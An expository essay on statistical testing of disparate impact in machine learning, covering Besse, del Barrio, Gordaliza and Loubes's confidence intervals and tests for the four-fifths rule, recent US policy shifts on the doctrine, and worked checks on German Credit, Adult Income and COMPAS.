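# Jean-Michel Loubes on testing and certifying disparate impact in machine learning

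## Disparate impact and why a single figure is not enough

Disparate impact is a gap in how often two groups of people receive a favourable decision, such as a job offer or a loan, whatever the decision-maker intended. Researchers in machine learning fairness usually express it as the ratio of the two groups' rates, and they often judge a model by that number alone. In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) objected that the field has many fairness criteria but often uses them "as a score without statistical control". The ratio comes from a sample of people, and a different sample would have given a different ratio. They proposed reporting it with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far off the ratio could be.

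Philippe Besse, Eustasio del Barrio, Paula Gordaliza and Jean-Michel Loubes, statisticians in Toulouse and Valladolid, wrote the paper. According to a biography from BCAM, a mathematics centre in the Basque Country, Loubes finished a doctorate in Toulouse in 2001, worked as a researcher for the French research agency CNRS at Paris-Sud and Montpellier, and became a professor in Toulouse in 2007. He is now on leave from the professorship and is a research director at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Loubes (2025) lists among his current work Regalia, a project on auditing AI models for bias, and a seat on the French and European committees that write technical standards for AI.

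### Two rates and their ratio

The protected attribute, written S, is the characteristic that should not count against anyone, such as sex or origin. It divides people into a group that may be at a disadvantage (S=0) and a reference group (S=1). A decision is either favourable or unfavourable. Statistical parity is the situation in which both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. The disparate impact index, or DI, shows how far a set of decisions is from parity:

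DI = (rate of favourable decisions in group S=0) / (rate of favourable decisions in group S=1)

A value of 1 means equal rates. A value of 0.5 means that people in group S=0 get the favourable decision half as often.

Besse and his co-authors compute the index both for the outcomes already on record, Y, and for the decisions of a model, g. They call the first figure DI(Y) and the second DI(g). Suppose an employer has records on 500 women and 500 men who applied for jobs, and hired 160 of the women and 200 of the men. The rates are 32% and 40%, so DI(Y) is 0.80. A model trained on those records then picks 140 of the women and 200 of the men. Its rates are 28% and 40%, so DI(g) is 0.70. Nobody could tell from DI(g) alone that the records already had a gap and the model widened it.

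Besse and colleagues acknowledge that the index is crude. It doesn't measure whether the employer picked the right people. They point out that an employer could reach parity by changing rejections to acceptances for randomly chosen women. They objected to reporting the index without error bars, and left the choice of criterion to others.

### The four-fifths rule

The conventional line between acceptable and suspicious is 0.8. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, trace it to California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, which introduced it in 1971. That year the US Supreme Court decided Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, criteria that had little to do with job performance and disproportionately excluded black applicants. The court held that this violated Title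 VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on job discrimination, even without intent to discriminate.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which made the four-fifths rule national. Under the current text (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. A rate below that threshold prompts scrutiny, but an employer can still defend a test by showing that the test measures what the job requires.

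Under the same paragraph of the guidelines, a gap smaller than the four-fifths line can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere. American regulators therefore had the concern raised in the 2018 paper forty years earlier, though this paragraph gives no formula for addressing it. The field of machine learning adopted the threshold but, if Besse and his co-authors are right, mostly dropped the qualifications.

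Federal legal support for the rule is now weak. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went much further on 9 June 2026, when its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion mainly argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results, whatever their intent, will start making decisions by race to keep results equal. On its reading, unequal results matter only where they suggest that intentional discrimination is likely, and the plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused them.

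Other agencies have been dropping the doctrine too. In July 2026 the Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations effective 31 July, as Ntlakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is under review at the White House.

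Disparate impact remains in Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991, and the June opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims standing, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. An employer that screens résumés with a model therefore still has a reason to know the model's DI, even if the EEOC is unlikely to ask for it.

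### One population, many samples

If a model gives a favourable decision to 40% of group S=1 and 34% of group S=0, its true DI is 0.85, above the 0.8 threshold. An auditor can't examine the whole population, so she computes the index from a sample drawn half from each group. The result is a point estimate, a single value with no measure of its uncertainty.

A sample of 100 people should contain about 20 favourable decisions in group S=1 and 17 in group S=0. If chance produces only 15 in group S=0, two fewer than expected, the estimated disparate impact is 0.75 and the model looks discriminatory.

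Besse and his co-authors proved that, in large samples, the estimates from repeated draws follow a bell-shaped normal curve centred on the true value. From the width of that curve one can work out how often the auditor gets the wrong impression. With 100 people, the estimate falls below 0.8 in about 41% of samples. With 1,000 people it still does so in about 24%. It takes 10,000 people to bring the figure down to about 1%. (The normal curve is only an approximation at 100 people, but a direct calculation with binomial probabilities changes these figures by a percentage point at most.)

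A single figure can be wrong in the other direction just as easily. If the true rates are 40% and 30%, the true DI is 0.75, but more than a fifth of samples of 1,000 people give a figure of 0.8 or above. A model that treats both groups identically, with a rate of 40% in each, falls below 0.8 in nearly one in five samples of 100 people. Specialists in personnel selection already knew this. An early study in *Management Science*, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, calculated both kinds of error for a range of passing rates and found that the rule would miss many real cases and flag fair practices "a substantial fraction of the time".

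A large total sample can also make the estimate look more reliable than it is. In their survey, Besse and colleagues warn that the estimate may be unstable when one group is much smaller than the other. For the model with a true DI of 0.85, if only 100 of the 1,000 people sampled belong to group S=0, the share of samples below 0.8 rises from 24% to about 34%. With 10,000 people, a tenth of them in S=0, the share is still about 10%, because the precision of the estimate is limited by how precisely the smaller group's rate is measured.

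### An experiment with 200 models

All of that assumes a fixed model and a known population. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) instead trained many models on different samples of real text. They used Bios, which contains about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. The task was to predict the occupation from the text, much as a job-recommendation service might. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies), keeping the share of women in each occupation constant. They trained a copy of DistilBERT, a small language model then common for such work, on 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%. The resulting 200 models had overall accuracy between 72% and 86%.

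For each occupation they measured three gender gaps, all as differences between women and men rather than as ratios:

- The group parity gap compares how often the model assigns the occupation to each gender. It is the subtraction version of DI.
- The true positive rate gap compares how often the model recognises people who really have the occupation.
- The predictive parity gap compares how often the model is right when it assigns the occupation.

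In the small samples, the gaps sometimes changed sign. Most of the models showed a true positive rate gap against women among surgeons, but some trained on samples of 10,000 or 20,000 showed a gap against men. The group parity gap for physicians also changed sign. A company that trained one model on one such sample could have reported either result in good faith. The paper's premise is that many industrial language applications use small datasets.

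The reason is that the numbers are based on so few people. The test sets contained on average 41 predicted surgeons at the smallest sample size, and 115, 334 and 903 at the larger ones. Only 15% of the surgeons in Bios are women. A sample of 10,000 biographies includes 51 women surgeons, and about 15 of them end up in the test set, so each one the model gets right or wrong changes its success rate on women surgeons by almost seven percentage points.

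Group parity varied least, and Jourdan and colleagues recommend it for small datasets because it uses everyone the model labels a surgeon, not only those labeled correctly. I would not rely on this too heavily.

Surgeons make up only about 3% of the biographies, so the group parity gap is a difference between two small percentages and can't vary much in absolute terms. Jourdan and her co-authors caution that a metric should be chosen for what it means in the application, not just for its stability.

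More data made the gaps more stable, but the metrics still disagreed. At 120,000 biographies, the models favoured men on one metric and women on another for several occupations, including nurses and architects. For physicians, the expected result was a gap against women or no gap, but all three metrics showed a gap against men. A simple correction replaced every first name with "Camille" and gave all the biographies the same gender's pronouns and titles. For surgeons and physicians, this moved two of the metrics in favour of women and the third in favour of men. Error bars can't resolve such disagreements, because the metrics measure different things.

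The spread across the 50 models at each size comes from changes in both the test data and the model from one sample to the next. The interval in the 2018 paper covers only the variation from the test data. It treats the model as fixed and measures how precisely a sample estimates that model's DI, which is the relevant uncertainty for an auditor with one finished model.

### Intervals and hypotheses

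If her sample of 1,000 people, half from each group, gives an estimate of 0.85, with rates of 34% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.99. This interval includes 0.8, so the sample is compatible with a model that fails the four-fifths rule and with one that passes comfortably. The same estimate from 10,000 people has an interval from about 0.81 to 0.89, which is entirely above 0.8. A reader who is given only the 0.85 can't tell these two situations apart.

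The 95% means that if many auditors each drew a sample and computed an interval in this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true DI. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the sample came from the wrong population, or the records of who belongs to which group are faulty, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true DI.

A statistical test turns the same information into a decision. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, a statement she keeps unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. Her null hypothesis might be "the DI is 0.8 or less" or "the DI is at least 0.8". With an estimate of 0.85 from 1,000 people, she can reject neither, so she keeps whichever one she started from.

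## How the confidence interval is built

The auditor's interval of 0.71 to 0.99, for a sample of 1,000 people, comes from Theorem 3.1 of the 2018 paper by Besse and colleagues. The short proof uses two standard tools, the central limit theorem and the delta method.

### Four averages and a ratio

For each person in the sample, the auditor answers four yes-or-no questions, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

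1. Is this person in group S=0, with a favourable decision?
2. Is this person in group S=1, with a favourable decision?
3. Is this person in group S=0?
4. Is this person in group S=1?

She then averages each column of answers, which gives four proportions, x1 to x4. With 500 people in each group and favourable rates of 34% and 40%, they are 0.17, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.50. The rate in group S=0 is x1/x3 and the rate in group S=1 is x2/x4, so the estimated index, which the paper calls T_n, is

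T_n = x1·x4 / (x2·x3) = (0.17 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.85

If the people in the sample are independent draws from one population, then by the central limit theorem the four averages follow a normal curve around their true values once the sample is large. Their spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The averages are also correlated, because they count overlapping or mutually exclusive groups. For example, everyone who counts towards x1 also counts towards x3, and nobody counts towards both x3 and x4. A four-by-four covariance matrix, Σ, records these links.

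But the auditor wants the ratio, and a ratio of normal quantities is not normal. The delta method approximates the ratio near the true values with a linear function, which is normal when its inputs are. For instance, if x2 rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.8095, and the linear approximation gives 0.8075. This error matters less in larger samples because the averages vary less.

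The straight line has one slope for each of the four averages. Writing ∇φ for the list of slopes, the theorem gives the variance as σ² = ∇φᵀ Σ ∇φ, and the interval follows:

T_n ± z·σ/√n

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, the distance from the centre of a standard normal curve that leaves 2.5% in each tail. σ depends on the unknown true rates, so the auditor estimates it using the rates from her sample.

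### A shorter formula

The matrix makes the result look harder than it is. Write a and b for the favourable rates in groups S=0 and S=1, and n0 and n1 for the number of people in each. The squared standard error, σ²/n, is then

DI² × [ (1−a)/(a·n0) + (1−b)/(b·n1) ]

This agrees with the theorem. The quantity ∇φᵀ Σ ∇φ is the variance of a weighted sum of one person's four answers, with the slopes as weights. If p0 and p1 are the true values of x1 and x2, and π0 and π1 are those of x3 and x4, then the slopes are DI times 1/p0, −1/p1, −1/π0 and 1/π1.

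Someone in group S=0 therefore contributes 1/p0 − 1/π0 with a favourable decision and −1/π0 without one. Since p0 = a·π0, these contributions have mean zero and variance (1−a)/(a·π0²) within the group. The group makes up a share π0 of the population, so it adds (1−a)/(a·π0) to the total variance. Similarly, group S=1 adds (1−b)/(b·π1). Dividing the total by n and replacing n·π0 and n·π1 with the group sizes gives the short formula. For the auditor's sample, the full matrix and the short formula both give σ² = 4.97, so the standard error is 0.071 and the margin is 0.14 on either side of 0.85.

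The short formula also shows that the precision depends on the number of favourable decisions in each group, which is a·n0 for S=0 and b·n1 for S=1. An auditor with 1,000 people in each group has plenty of data if the model accepts 40% of them. If it accepts 1%, she has ten acceptances per group, and an estimate of exactly 1 has an interval from 0.13 to 1.87.

### The German Credit example

Besse and colleagues apply the interval to German Credit, a set of 1,000 loans that fairness researchers often use, and report a DI by origin of 0.77 with an interval of [0.68, 0.87]. They don't print the counts behind these figures, but the original data file supplies them:

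| Label in the original file | Good credits | People | Rate | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker (S=0) | 667 | 963 | 69.3% | 12% |
| Not a foreign worker (S=1) | 33 | 37 | 89.2% | 88% |

The ratio of the two rates is 0.7766, which rounds to 0.78, so the authors seem to have truncated it to two decimals instead of rounding. The squared standard error is 0.7766² × (0.307/667 + 0.108/33), or about 0.00225. That makes the standard error 0.047 and the interval 0.68 to 0.87, as published.

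The 37 people in the smaller group account for nearly 90% of the variance. Sampling ten times as many people in the larger group would only reduce the margin from 0.093 to 0.088. If one more of those 37 had defaulted, the estimate would have been 0.80 instead of 0.78.

The labels in the table are also reversed. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of more than 200 datasets, reports that the popular release of German Credit reverses the coding of foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appear to be German. The 37 people are the foreign workers. The arithmetic is still correct, but 0.77 is the rate for Germans divided by the rate for foreign workers, and the index for foreign workers is about 1.29.

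Other researchers have made the same mistake. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) modelled good-credit rates of 69% for "foreign" borrowers and 89% for others, and suggested there may be discrimination against foreign workers.

Everyone in the data had already received a loan, and the label "good credit" records whether they repaid it on time, not a decision by the bank. Besse and colleagues nonetheless treat the figure as a measure of the bank's decision rule.

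### The comparison with the bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the data. From a dataset of n people, a computer draws n people at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the index for this sample, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the results is an estimate of the spread an auditor would see if she kept drawing new samples from the population. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, mentions this kind of resampling as an alternative to the formula.

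In their 2020 survey, Besse and colleagues compared the formula with the bootstrap on Adult Income, which holds about 48,000 records from a 1994 US census survey. The favourable outcome is an income above $50,000, and the groups are women and men. The formula gave an interval of [0.349, 0.384], and 1,000 bootstrap replicates gave [0.349, 0.385]. They recommend the formula because it takes far less computing time.

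They also write that the bootstrap simulations "remain in the confidence interval". That can't be literally true of a well-calibrated 95% interval, since about 50 of the 1,000 simulations should fall outside it.

The main table of the same survey gives a slightly different interval for gender, [0.3428, 0.3765] around 0.3597. Applying the short formula to the full dataset, in which 1,769 of 16,192 women and 9,918 of 32,650 men earn above the income threshold, gives the same interval to four decimal places. The bootstrap comparison is centred near 0.367, so it probably used a differently cleaned version of the data.

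The agreement suggests that the algebra is right, but it is little evidence of how the methods behave on small samples. The smallest count in the Adult calculation is 1,769 high-earning women. With counts that large, the normal curve fits very well and any two sensible methods will agree.

In German Credit the smallest count is four, the number of defaults among the 37. Calculating where bootstrap replicates would fall gives an interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.88, while the formula gives 0.68 to 0.87. The difference is modest, but it is more than ten times the difference on Adult. The bootstrap isn't a reliable check here either, because it can only resample the same four defaults.

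### An older interval for the same ratio

Personnel psychologists had a confidence interval for this ratio well before 2018. Morris and Lobsenz published theirs in *Personnel Psychology* in 2000, calling the ratio the "adverse impact ratio". *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review of the legal and statistical literature, credits them with first promoting estimation of the ratio with a confidence interval. Morris and Lobsenz also found that at the conventional 5% level, both their method and the usual test of the difference between two rates had low power, so they often missed real disparities.

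Epidemiologists have used the same ratio, which they call the risk ratio, for even longer. The review cites a 1978 comparison of several confidence intervals for it.

The 2018 paper doesn't cite Morris and Lobsenz. The 2020 survey does, and in it Besse and colleagues write that their own interval, unlike the earlier one, "does not rely on Gaussian approximation". This is wrong. By Theorem 3.1, the estimate approaches a Gaussian (normal) distribution as the sample grows, and the 1.96 in the interval comes from that distribution.

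Perhaps they meant that they derive the normal curve from yes-or-no data instead of assuming that the data are normal. But that doesn't separate them from Morris and Lobsenz, whose interval comes from applying the same approximation to the logarithm of the ratio. On the log scale, the standard error is the square root of the bracket in the short formula:

s = √[ (1−a)/(a·n0) + (1−b)/(b·n1) ]

The interval then runs from DI·e^(−1.96·s) to DI·e^(1.96·s). For German Credit this gives 0.69 to 0.88, close to the published interval. The 2018 paper's main contribution was to bring the method to machine learning, where few people were using it, and to extend it to other fairness measures.

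The choice of scale matters much more in small samples. Suppose a model accepts 3 of 20 people in group S=0 and 8 of 20 in group S=1. The estimated ratio is 0.375, and the direct interval runs from −0.06 to 0.81. Its lower end is impossible because a ratio of two rates can't be negative, and its upper end rules out equal treatment, which is a ratio of 1. The log interval runs from 0.12 to 1.21, which includes equal treatment.

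The fair-housing review recommends the log scale for samples of around 50 people or fewer, because the direct method is erratic there. For larger samples, it recommends the direct interval as the more cautious choice in court. It describes log intervals as generally narrower, which is true of the one-sided lower bounds in its tables, but a two-sided log interval is always slightly wider than the direct one.

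### Where the approximation fails

The normal approximation for a group's rate is unreliable when the group has too few favourable or unfavourable decisions. A common rule of thumb, which *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* repeats, requires at least five of each. German Credit narrowly fails because one group of 37 has only four defaults.

A binomial calculation shows that if the true rates equalled the observed ones, the direct interval would contain the true ratio in about 91% of samples instead of 95%. Nearly all the misses happen when, by chance, at most two of the 37 default. The estimated ratio is then too low, and the interval is too narrow because a group with hardly any defaults seems to vary little. The log interval does no better in this case.

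The direct interval has zero width when the model accepts nobody in group S=0. If a model accepts none of 20 people in group S=0 and 8 of 20 in group S=1, the estimate and its standard error are both 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. Yet a model that accepts 14% of group S=0 would still turn down all 20 in about one sample in twenty, and its true DI could easily be 0.35. The log scale doesn't help, because zero has no logarithm. One common repair is to add 0.5 to each count before calculating. If group S=1 has no acceptances, the ratio is undefined.

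The theorem also assumes that the people are independent draws from the population of interest. Repeat applications from one person, or many applications handled by the same branch, carry less information than the formula assumes, so the interval is usually too narrow.

Surveys that deliberately sample some people more heavily than others cause a related problem. In the fair-housing review's comparison of black and white household incomes in Washington, D.C., including the survey's weights lowered both the estimated ratios and their lower confidence bounds. The Adult data also come from a weighted survey, but Besse and colleagues dropped the weight column because they found its meaning unclear. Their narrow interval therefore describes the American population only if the weights make little difference.

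German Credit is further from a random sample. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected version of the data, the 700 good and 300 bad loans are a stratified sample with the bad ones "heavily oversampled". The oversampling shifts the estimated ratio. If only 5% of the bank's loans had gone bad, reweighting the same 1,000 records would move the estimate from 0.78 to 0.96, well outside the published interval.

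Because the theorem treats the model as fixed, the auditor needs records that were not used in training. A model that has memorised its training records will reproduce their outcomes, so on those records DI(g) will be close to DI(Y), however the model treats new applicants.

### Ratios of error rates

The same argument works for any ratio of two proportions. Besse and colleagues use it to compare the two groups' true positive rates. The short formula still applies, with a and b as the two true positive rates and n0 and n1 as the number of people in each group who had the good outcome. To compare how often favourable predictions are correct, the auditor counts only people who received one. Both comparisons use only part of the sample, so the interval will often be wider than the one for DI.

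The paper reports two ratios for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The ratio of true positive rates is 0.60, with an interval of [0.54, 0.65], and the ratio of true negative rates is 3.38, with an interval of [2.46, 4.3]. The second interval is far wider, even relative to its estimate. A ratio of 3.38 is possible only if the rate in the reference group is below 30%, and a low rate leaves few cases to count, which widens the interval.

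The printed versions of these extensions contain errors, so the short formula is safer to implement. The paper's definition of the true positive ratio divides each group's true positive rate a second time by the share of the population that belongs to the group and had the good outcome. On the Adult dataset, a model with identical true positive rates for women and men would score 5.6 under that definition instead of 1. The definitions of the other error-rate ratios have the same error.

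The estimator in Theorem 3.2 is the ordinary ratio of the two rates, except for a misprinted symbol that the proof corrects, so the definition is probably a mistake too. Two entries of the theorem's covariance matrix are also wrong, one because of a missing minus sign. A program that used the matrix as printed would produce intervals that are too wide. The 2020 survey repeats both errors.

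## Testing a model against the four-fifths threshold

An interval shows which values of the DI fit the sample, but an auditor often has to give a yes or no. Besse and colleagues therefore add a test of whether a model's DI exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the hypotheses are

H0: DI ≤ 0.8 against H1: DI > 0.8

The auditor measures how far her estimate lies above 0.8, in standard errors. She rejects the null hypothesis H0 when

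√n·(T_n − 0.8)/σ ≥ z(1−α)

Here α is the risk she will accept of passing a model whose true DI is 0.8 or less. For a risk of 5%, z(1−α) is 1.645, which is smaller than the 1.96 in the interval because only overestimates of DI count as errors in this test.

The rule printed in the paper instead rejects H0 when the probability that the left-hand side exceeds z(1−α) is at least α. That probability doesn't depend on the sample, so nobody could apply the rule to data. The version given here follows from the derivation just above the printed rule.

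For the auditor whose estimate was 0.85, the left-hand side is 0.71 with 1,000 people and 2.24 with 10,000. She can conclude that the DI is above 0.8 only with the larger sample. With 1,000 people and the same 40% rate in the reference group, she would have needed an estimate of about 0.92 to reach that conclusion.

### The burden of proof

The test starts by assuming that the model fails the four-fifths rule, so anyone claiming it passes has to supply the evidence. If the sample is small, even a perfectly fair model usually stays uncertified.

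The auditor can also reverse the hypotheses and take DI ≥ 0.8 as the null. She then declares a violation only if the left-hand side is −1.645 or lower. The burden of proof is now on whoever alleges a violation, and a small sample makes a violation harder to prove. If the left-hand side is between −1.645 and 1.645, she can establish neither compliance nor a violation.

Who should have to supply proof depends on which mistake is worse. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider a false alarm "less consequential than false certification of fairness". That is a good reason to make a company prove that its model meets the threshold before it receives a certificate. A court hearing a discrimination claim has equally good reason to ask the plaintiff for proof.

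### German Credit in both directions

For German Credit, the estimate of 0.777 and the standard error of 0.047 give a value of −0.49, far from either limit. If the true DI were exactly 0.8, an estimate this low or lower would occur in about 31% of samples. The data are therefore not enough to certify that the true DI is above 0.8 or to conclude that it is below.

Besse and colleagues report only half of this. They write that the index is not significantly lower than 0.8, so discrimination by the bank "can not be shown". That is correct if the null hypothesis is DI ≥ 0.8, but their own test has the opposite null, and under that test the bank fails to earn a certificate. A reader could easily take "can not be shown" to mean that the bank does not discriminate.

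The reversed labels are a bigger problem. The statistician Ulrike Grömping corrected them in a 2019 report. The UCI Machine Learning Repository refers users to that report and warns that the older data have "severe errors in the coding information". The version of the data for the programming language R, rchallenge's *german*, follows Grömping's corrections.

With the reversed labels corrected, the DI for foreign workers is 1.29, with an interval from 1.13 to 1.44 and a test statistic of 6.2. The result for the same 1,000 records changes from inconclusive to a clear pass.

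The published interval could not have revealed a problem with the labels, because its formula takes both the labels and the outcome as given. The outcome here is repayment, so passing the test would provide no information about whom the bank turned away.

### Do the models make the gap wider?

Besse and his co-authors use the Adult Income data to test whether a model widens a gap already present in the data. They fit a logistic regression (logit), which turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The table shows their estimates, with 95% intervals, comparing women with men and people of foreign origin with natives.

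| Protected attribute | Recorded incomes | Logit | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.36 [0.34, 0.39] | 0.25 [0.21, 0.30] | 0.32 [0.27, 0.37] |
| Origin | 0.60 [0.55, 0.64] | 0.51 [0.41, 0.60] | 0.58 [0.52, 0.61] |

All six intervals are far below 0.8, so the recorded incomes and both models clearly fail the four-fifths rule. Besse and colleagues also conclude that both models reinforce discrimination, because all four of the models' estimates are lower than those for the recorded incomes. But their paper argues against comparing estimates without their intervals, and only one of the models' four intervals, the logit's for sex, does not overlap the corresponding interval for the data.

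They are stricter in the next paragraph, where they compare these models with versions trained without the protected attributes and dismiss the small improvements as not statistically significant.

One of the intervals also looks misprinted. The formula centers each interval on its estimate, but the midpoint of [0.52, 0.61] is 0.565, not 0.58. Correcting either end would still leave an overlap with the data's interval.

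Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a crude test, though, and too strict. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, s, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates differ by more than 3.92s, while a direct test at the 5% level requires a difference of just 2.77s. Requiring separate intervals therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level.

Each model's estimates can be compared directly with the data's, using standard errors calculated from the widths of the published intervals. If the estimates are independent, the logit's differ from the data's by 4.2 standard errors for sex and 1.7 for origin, and the random forest's differ by 1.4 and 0.6. Only the logit's difference for sex exceeds the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the conclusion is the same as before.

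But the estimates probably aren't independent. If the authors computed DI(Y) and DI(g) partly on the same people, a sample with unusually many high-earning women would tend to raise both, and the difference between them would be more precise than this calculation assumes. With a correlation of 0.5, the logit's gap for origin would be about 2.1 standard errors, just past the cutoff. The paper doesn't report the correlation.

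The better method is to compute both indices on the same held-out people and then compute a confidence interval for the difference. The delta method can give this interval using two more averages, which are, for each group, the share of people who belong to it and have a favourable recorded outcome. The published figures are strong evidence that the logit widens the gap between women and men, but the other three claims are unproven.

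### COMPAS

The COMPAS data cover 7,214 defendants. Besse and his co-authors report a disparate impact (DI) of 0.76 [0.72, 0.81] for actual reoffending and 0.71 [0.68, 0.74] for the score. They write that the data are biased "but the level of discrimination is low".

It's hard to see why 0.71 counts as low disparity for COMPAS, since the whole interval is below 0.8 and the estimate is nearly six standard errors under the threshold. For German Credit, an estimate of 0.77 was close enough to the threshold for a discussion of significance. "Low" may have meant mild compared with Adult Income, or with COMPAS's own differences in error rates, but the four-fifths rule doesn't take either comparison into account.

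The paper doesn't state which outcome counts as favourable either. In the file of the same size that the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016, 39.4% of white defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants reoffended within two years. Dividing the white rate by the Black rate gives 0.765, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.81. This is so close to the published result that the paper probably counts reoffending as the "success" and compares only these two groups, although its text describes the groups as Caucasian and non-Caucasian.

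A more natural index would treat a low-risk score as the favourable decision. In ProPublica's file, 41.2% of Black defendants and 65.2% of white defendants scored 4 or less out of 10. That gives a DI of 0.63, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.66, which is even further from "low".

### How many people a certificate takes

A company that has to prove its model's DI is above 0.8 needs to know how much data to collect. Suppose the true DI is 0.9 and the company wants an 80% chance of passing the test (80% power). An estimate must be more than 1.645 standard errors above 0.8 to pass, and the expected estimate must be another 0.84 standard errors higher for four samples out of five to pass. The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 must therefore be at least 2.49 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.1/2.49, or about 0.040.

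Putting this into the short formula for the standard error gives the sample size. If the two groups are equally large, the company needs about 2,200 people when the reference group's rate is 50% and about 40,000 when it is 5%.

| True DI | People needed, reference rate 50% | People needed, reference rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 620 | 11,700 |
| 0.90 | 2,200 | 40,000 |
| 0.85 | 8,400 | 148,000 |

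Certifying a model that accepts one in twenty people takes a sample of nearly 12,000, even if the model treats both groups identically. The required sample is usually larger when the groups differ in size. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one kind of job. Requiring proof of compliance would leave these employers unable to certify their models, and requiring proof of a violation instead would let real violations go undetected.

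### Comparing whole score distributions

The DI depends on where the decision-maker puts the cutoff. A bank that accepts everyone with a predicted repayment probability above 50% could move the cutoff to 60% and get a different DI from the same model. To avoid this dependence, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes compare the two groups' full score distributions in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* (2018, published in *Information and Inference* in 2019).

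They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average cost of moving one distribution onto the other. For scores on a line and two groups of equal size it is easy to compute. Sort the scores in each group, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up, and average the squared gaps. That gives the squared distance, W². (The theorem also covers powers other than two, as long as they are greater than one.)

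The main result is that the estimate of W² is approximately normal in large samples, under fairly weak conditions on the distributions. The auditor chooses a limit Δ0 and takes as the null hypothesis that the distance W is at least Δ0. She rejects it when the estimate of W² is more than 1.645 standard errors below Δ0². As with the null hypothesis DI ≤ 0.8, she assumes a meaningful difference until the data show otherwise.

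Del Barrio and colleagues tried the test on simulated scores, with the distance limit set at 1. When the true distance was 1, the test wrongly certified similarity in 5.3% of runs with 1,000 people per group and in 7.4% with 50. When the true distance was 0.9, it correctly certified similarity in 74% of runs with 1,000 per group and in 17% with 50.

Someone still has to choose Δ0. On the Adult Income data, Loubes and his coauthors gradually moved the women's and men's data towards each other and tracked both the DI and W². The DI reached 0.8 when W² fell below 0.00225. The square root of 0.00225 is 0.047, which means that women and men at the same rank within their own groups differed by roughly five percentage points in their predicted probability of a high income.

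They conclude that controlling the distance also controls the DI. That holds along the path they followed in this dataset, but not in general. Suppose a model gives nearly every man a score close to 0.51 and nearly every woman a score close to 0.49. W² is about 0.0004, well within the limit. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the model accepts almost all the men and almost none of the women, so the DI is near zero. An auditor who knows the cutoff should also test the decisions.

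### Newer tests

Work from 2024 to 2026 takes up cases in which a single large-sample test of two groups breaks down.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method for small groups. When each group has at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, it uses a normal approximation like the one in the 2018 paper. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible and updates that assumption with the observed counts. The calculation then draws thousands of rates from the result to form an interval for the difference.

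They also work out when a group is too small for any test to detect a disparity. If a model refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the disparity is significant, because chance alone would refuse all 35 about 2.5% of the time. The null hypothesis is equal treatment, so a group of 20 can never produce a significant result in that setting, and the lack of one is not evidence of fairness.

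Testing many groups can produce too many false alarms. Cherian and Candès audited 58 overlapping groups in COMPAS, defined by race, sex and age. If every group met the standard exactly, a separate 5% test on each would produce about three false alarms on average. Their method instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false, here to 10%. For certificates, they use a stricter guarantee, with bounds that hold for all the groups at once.

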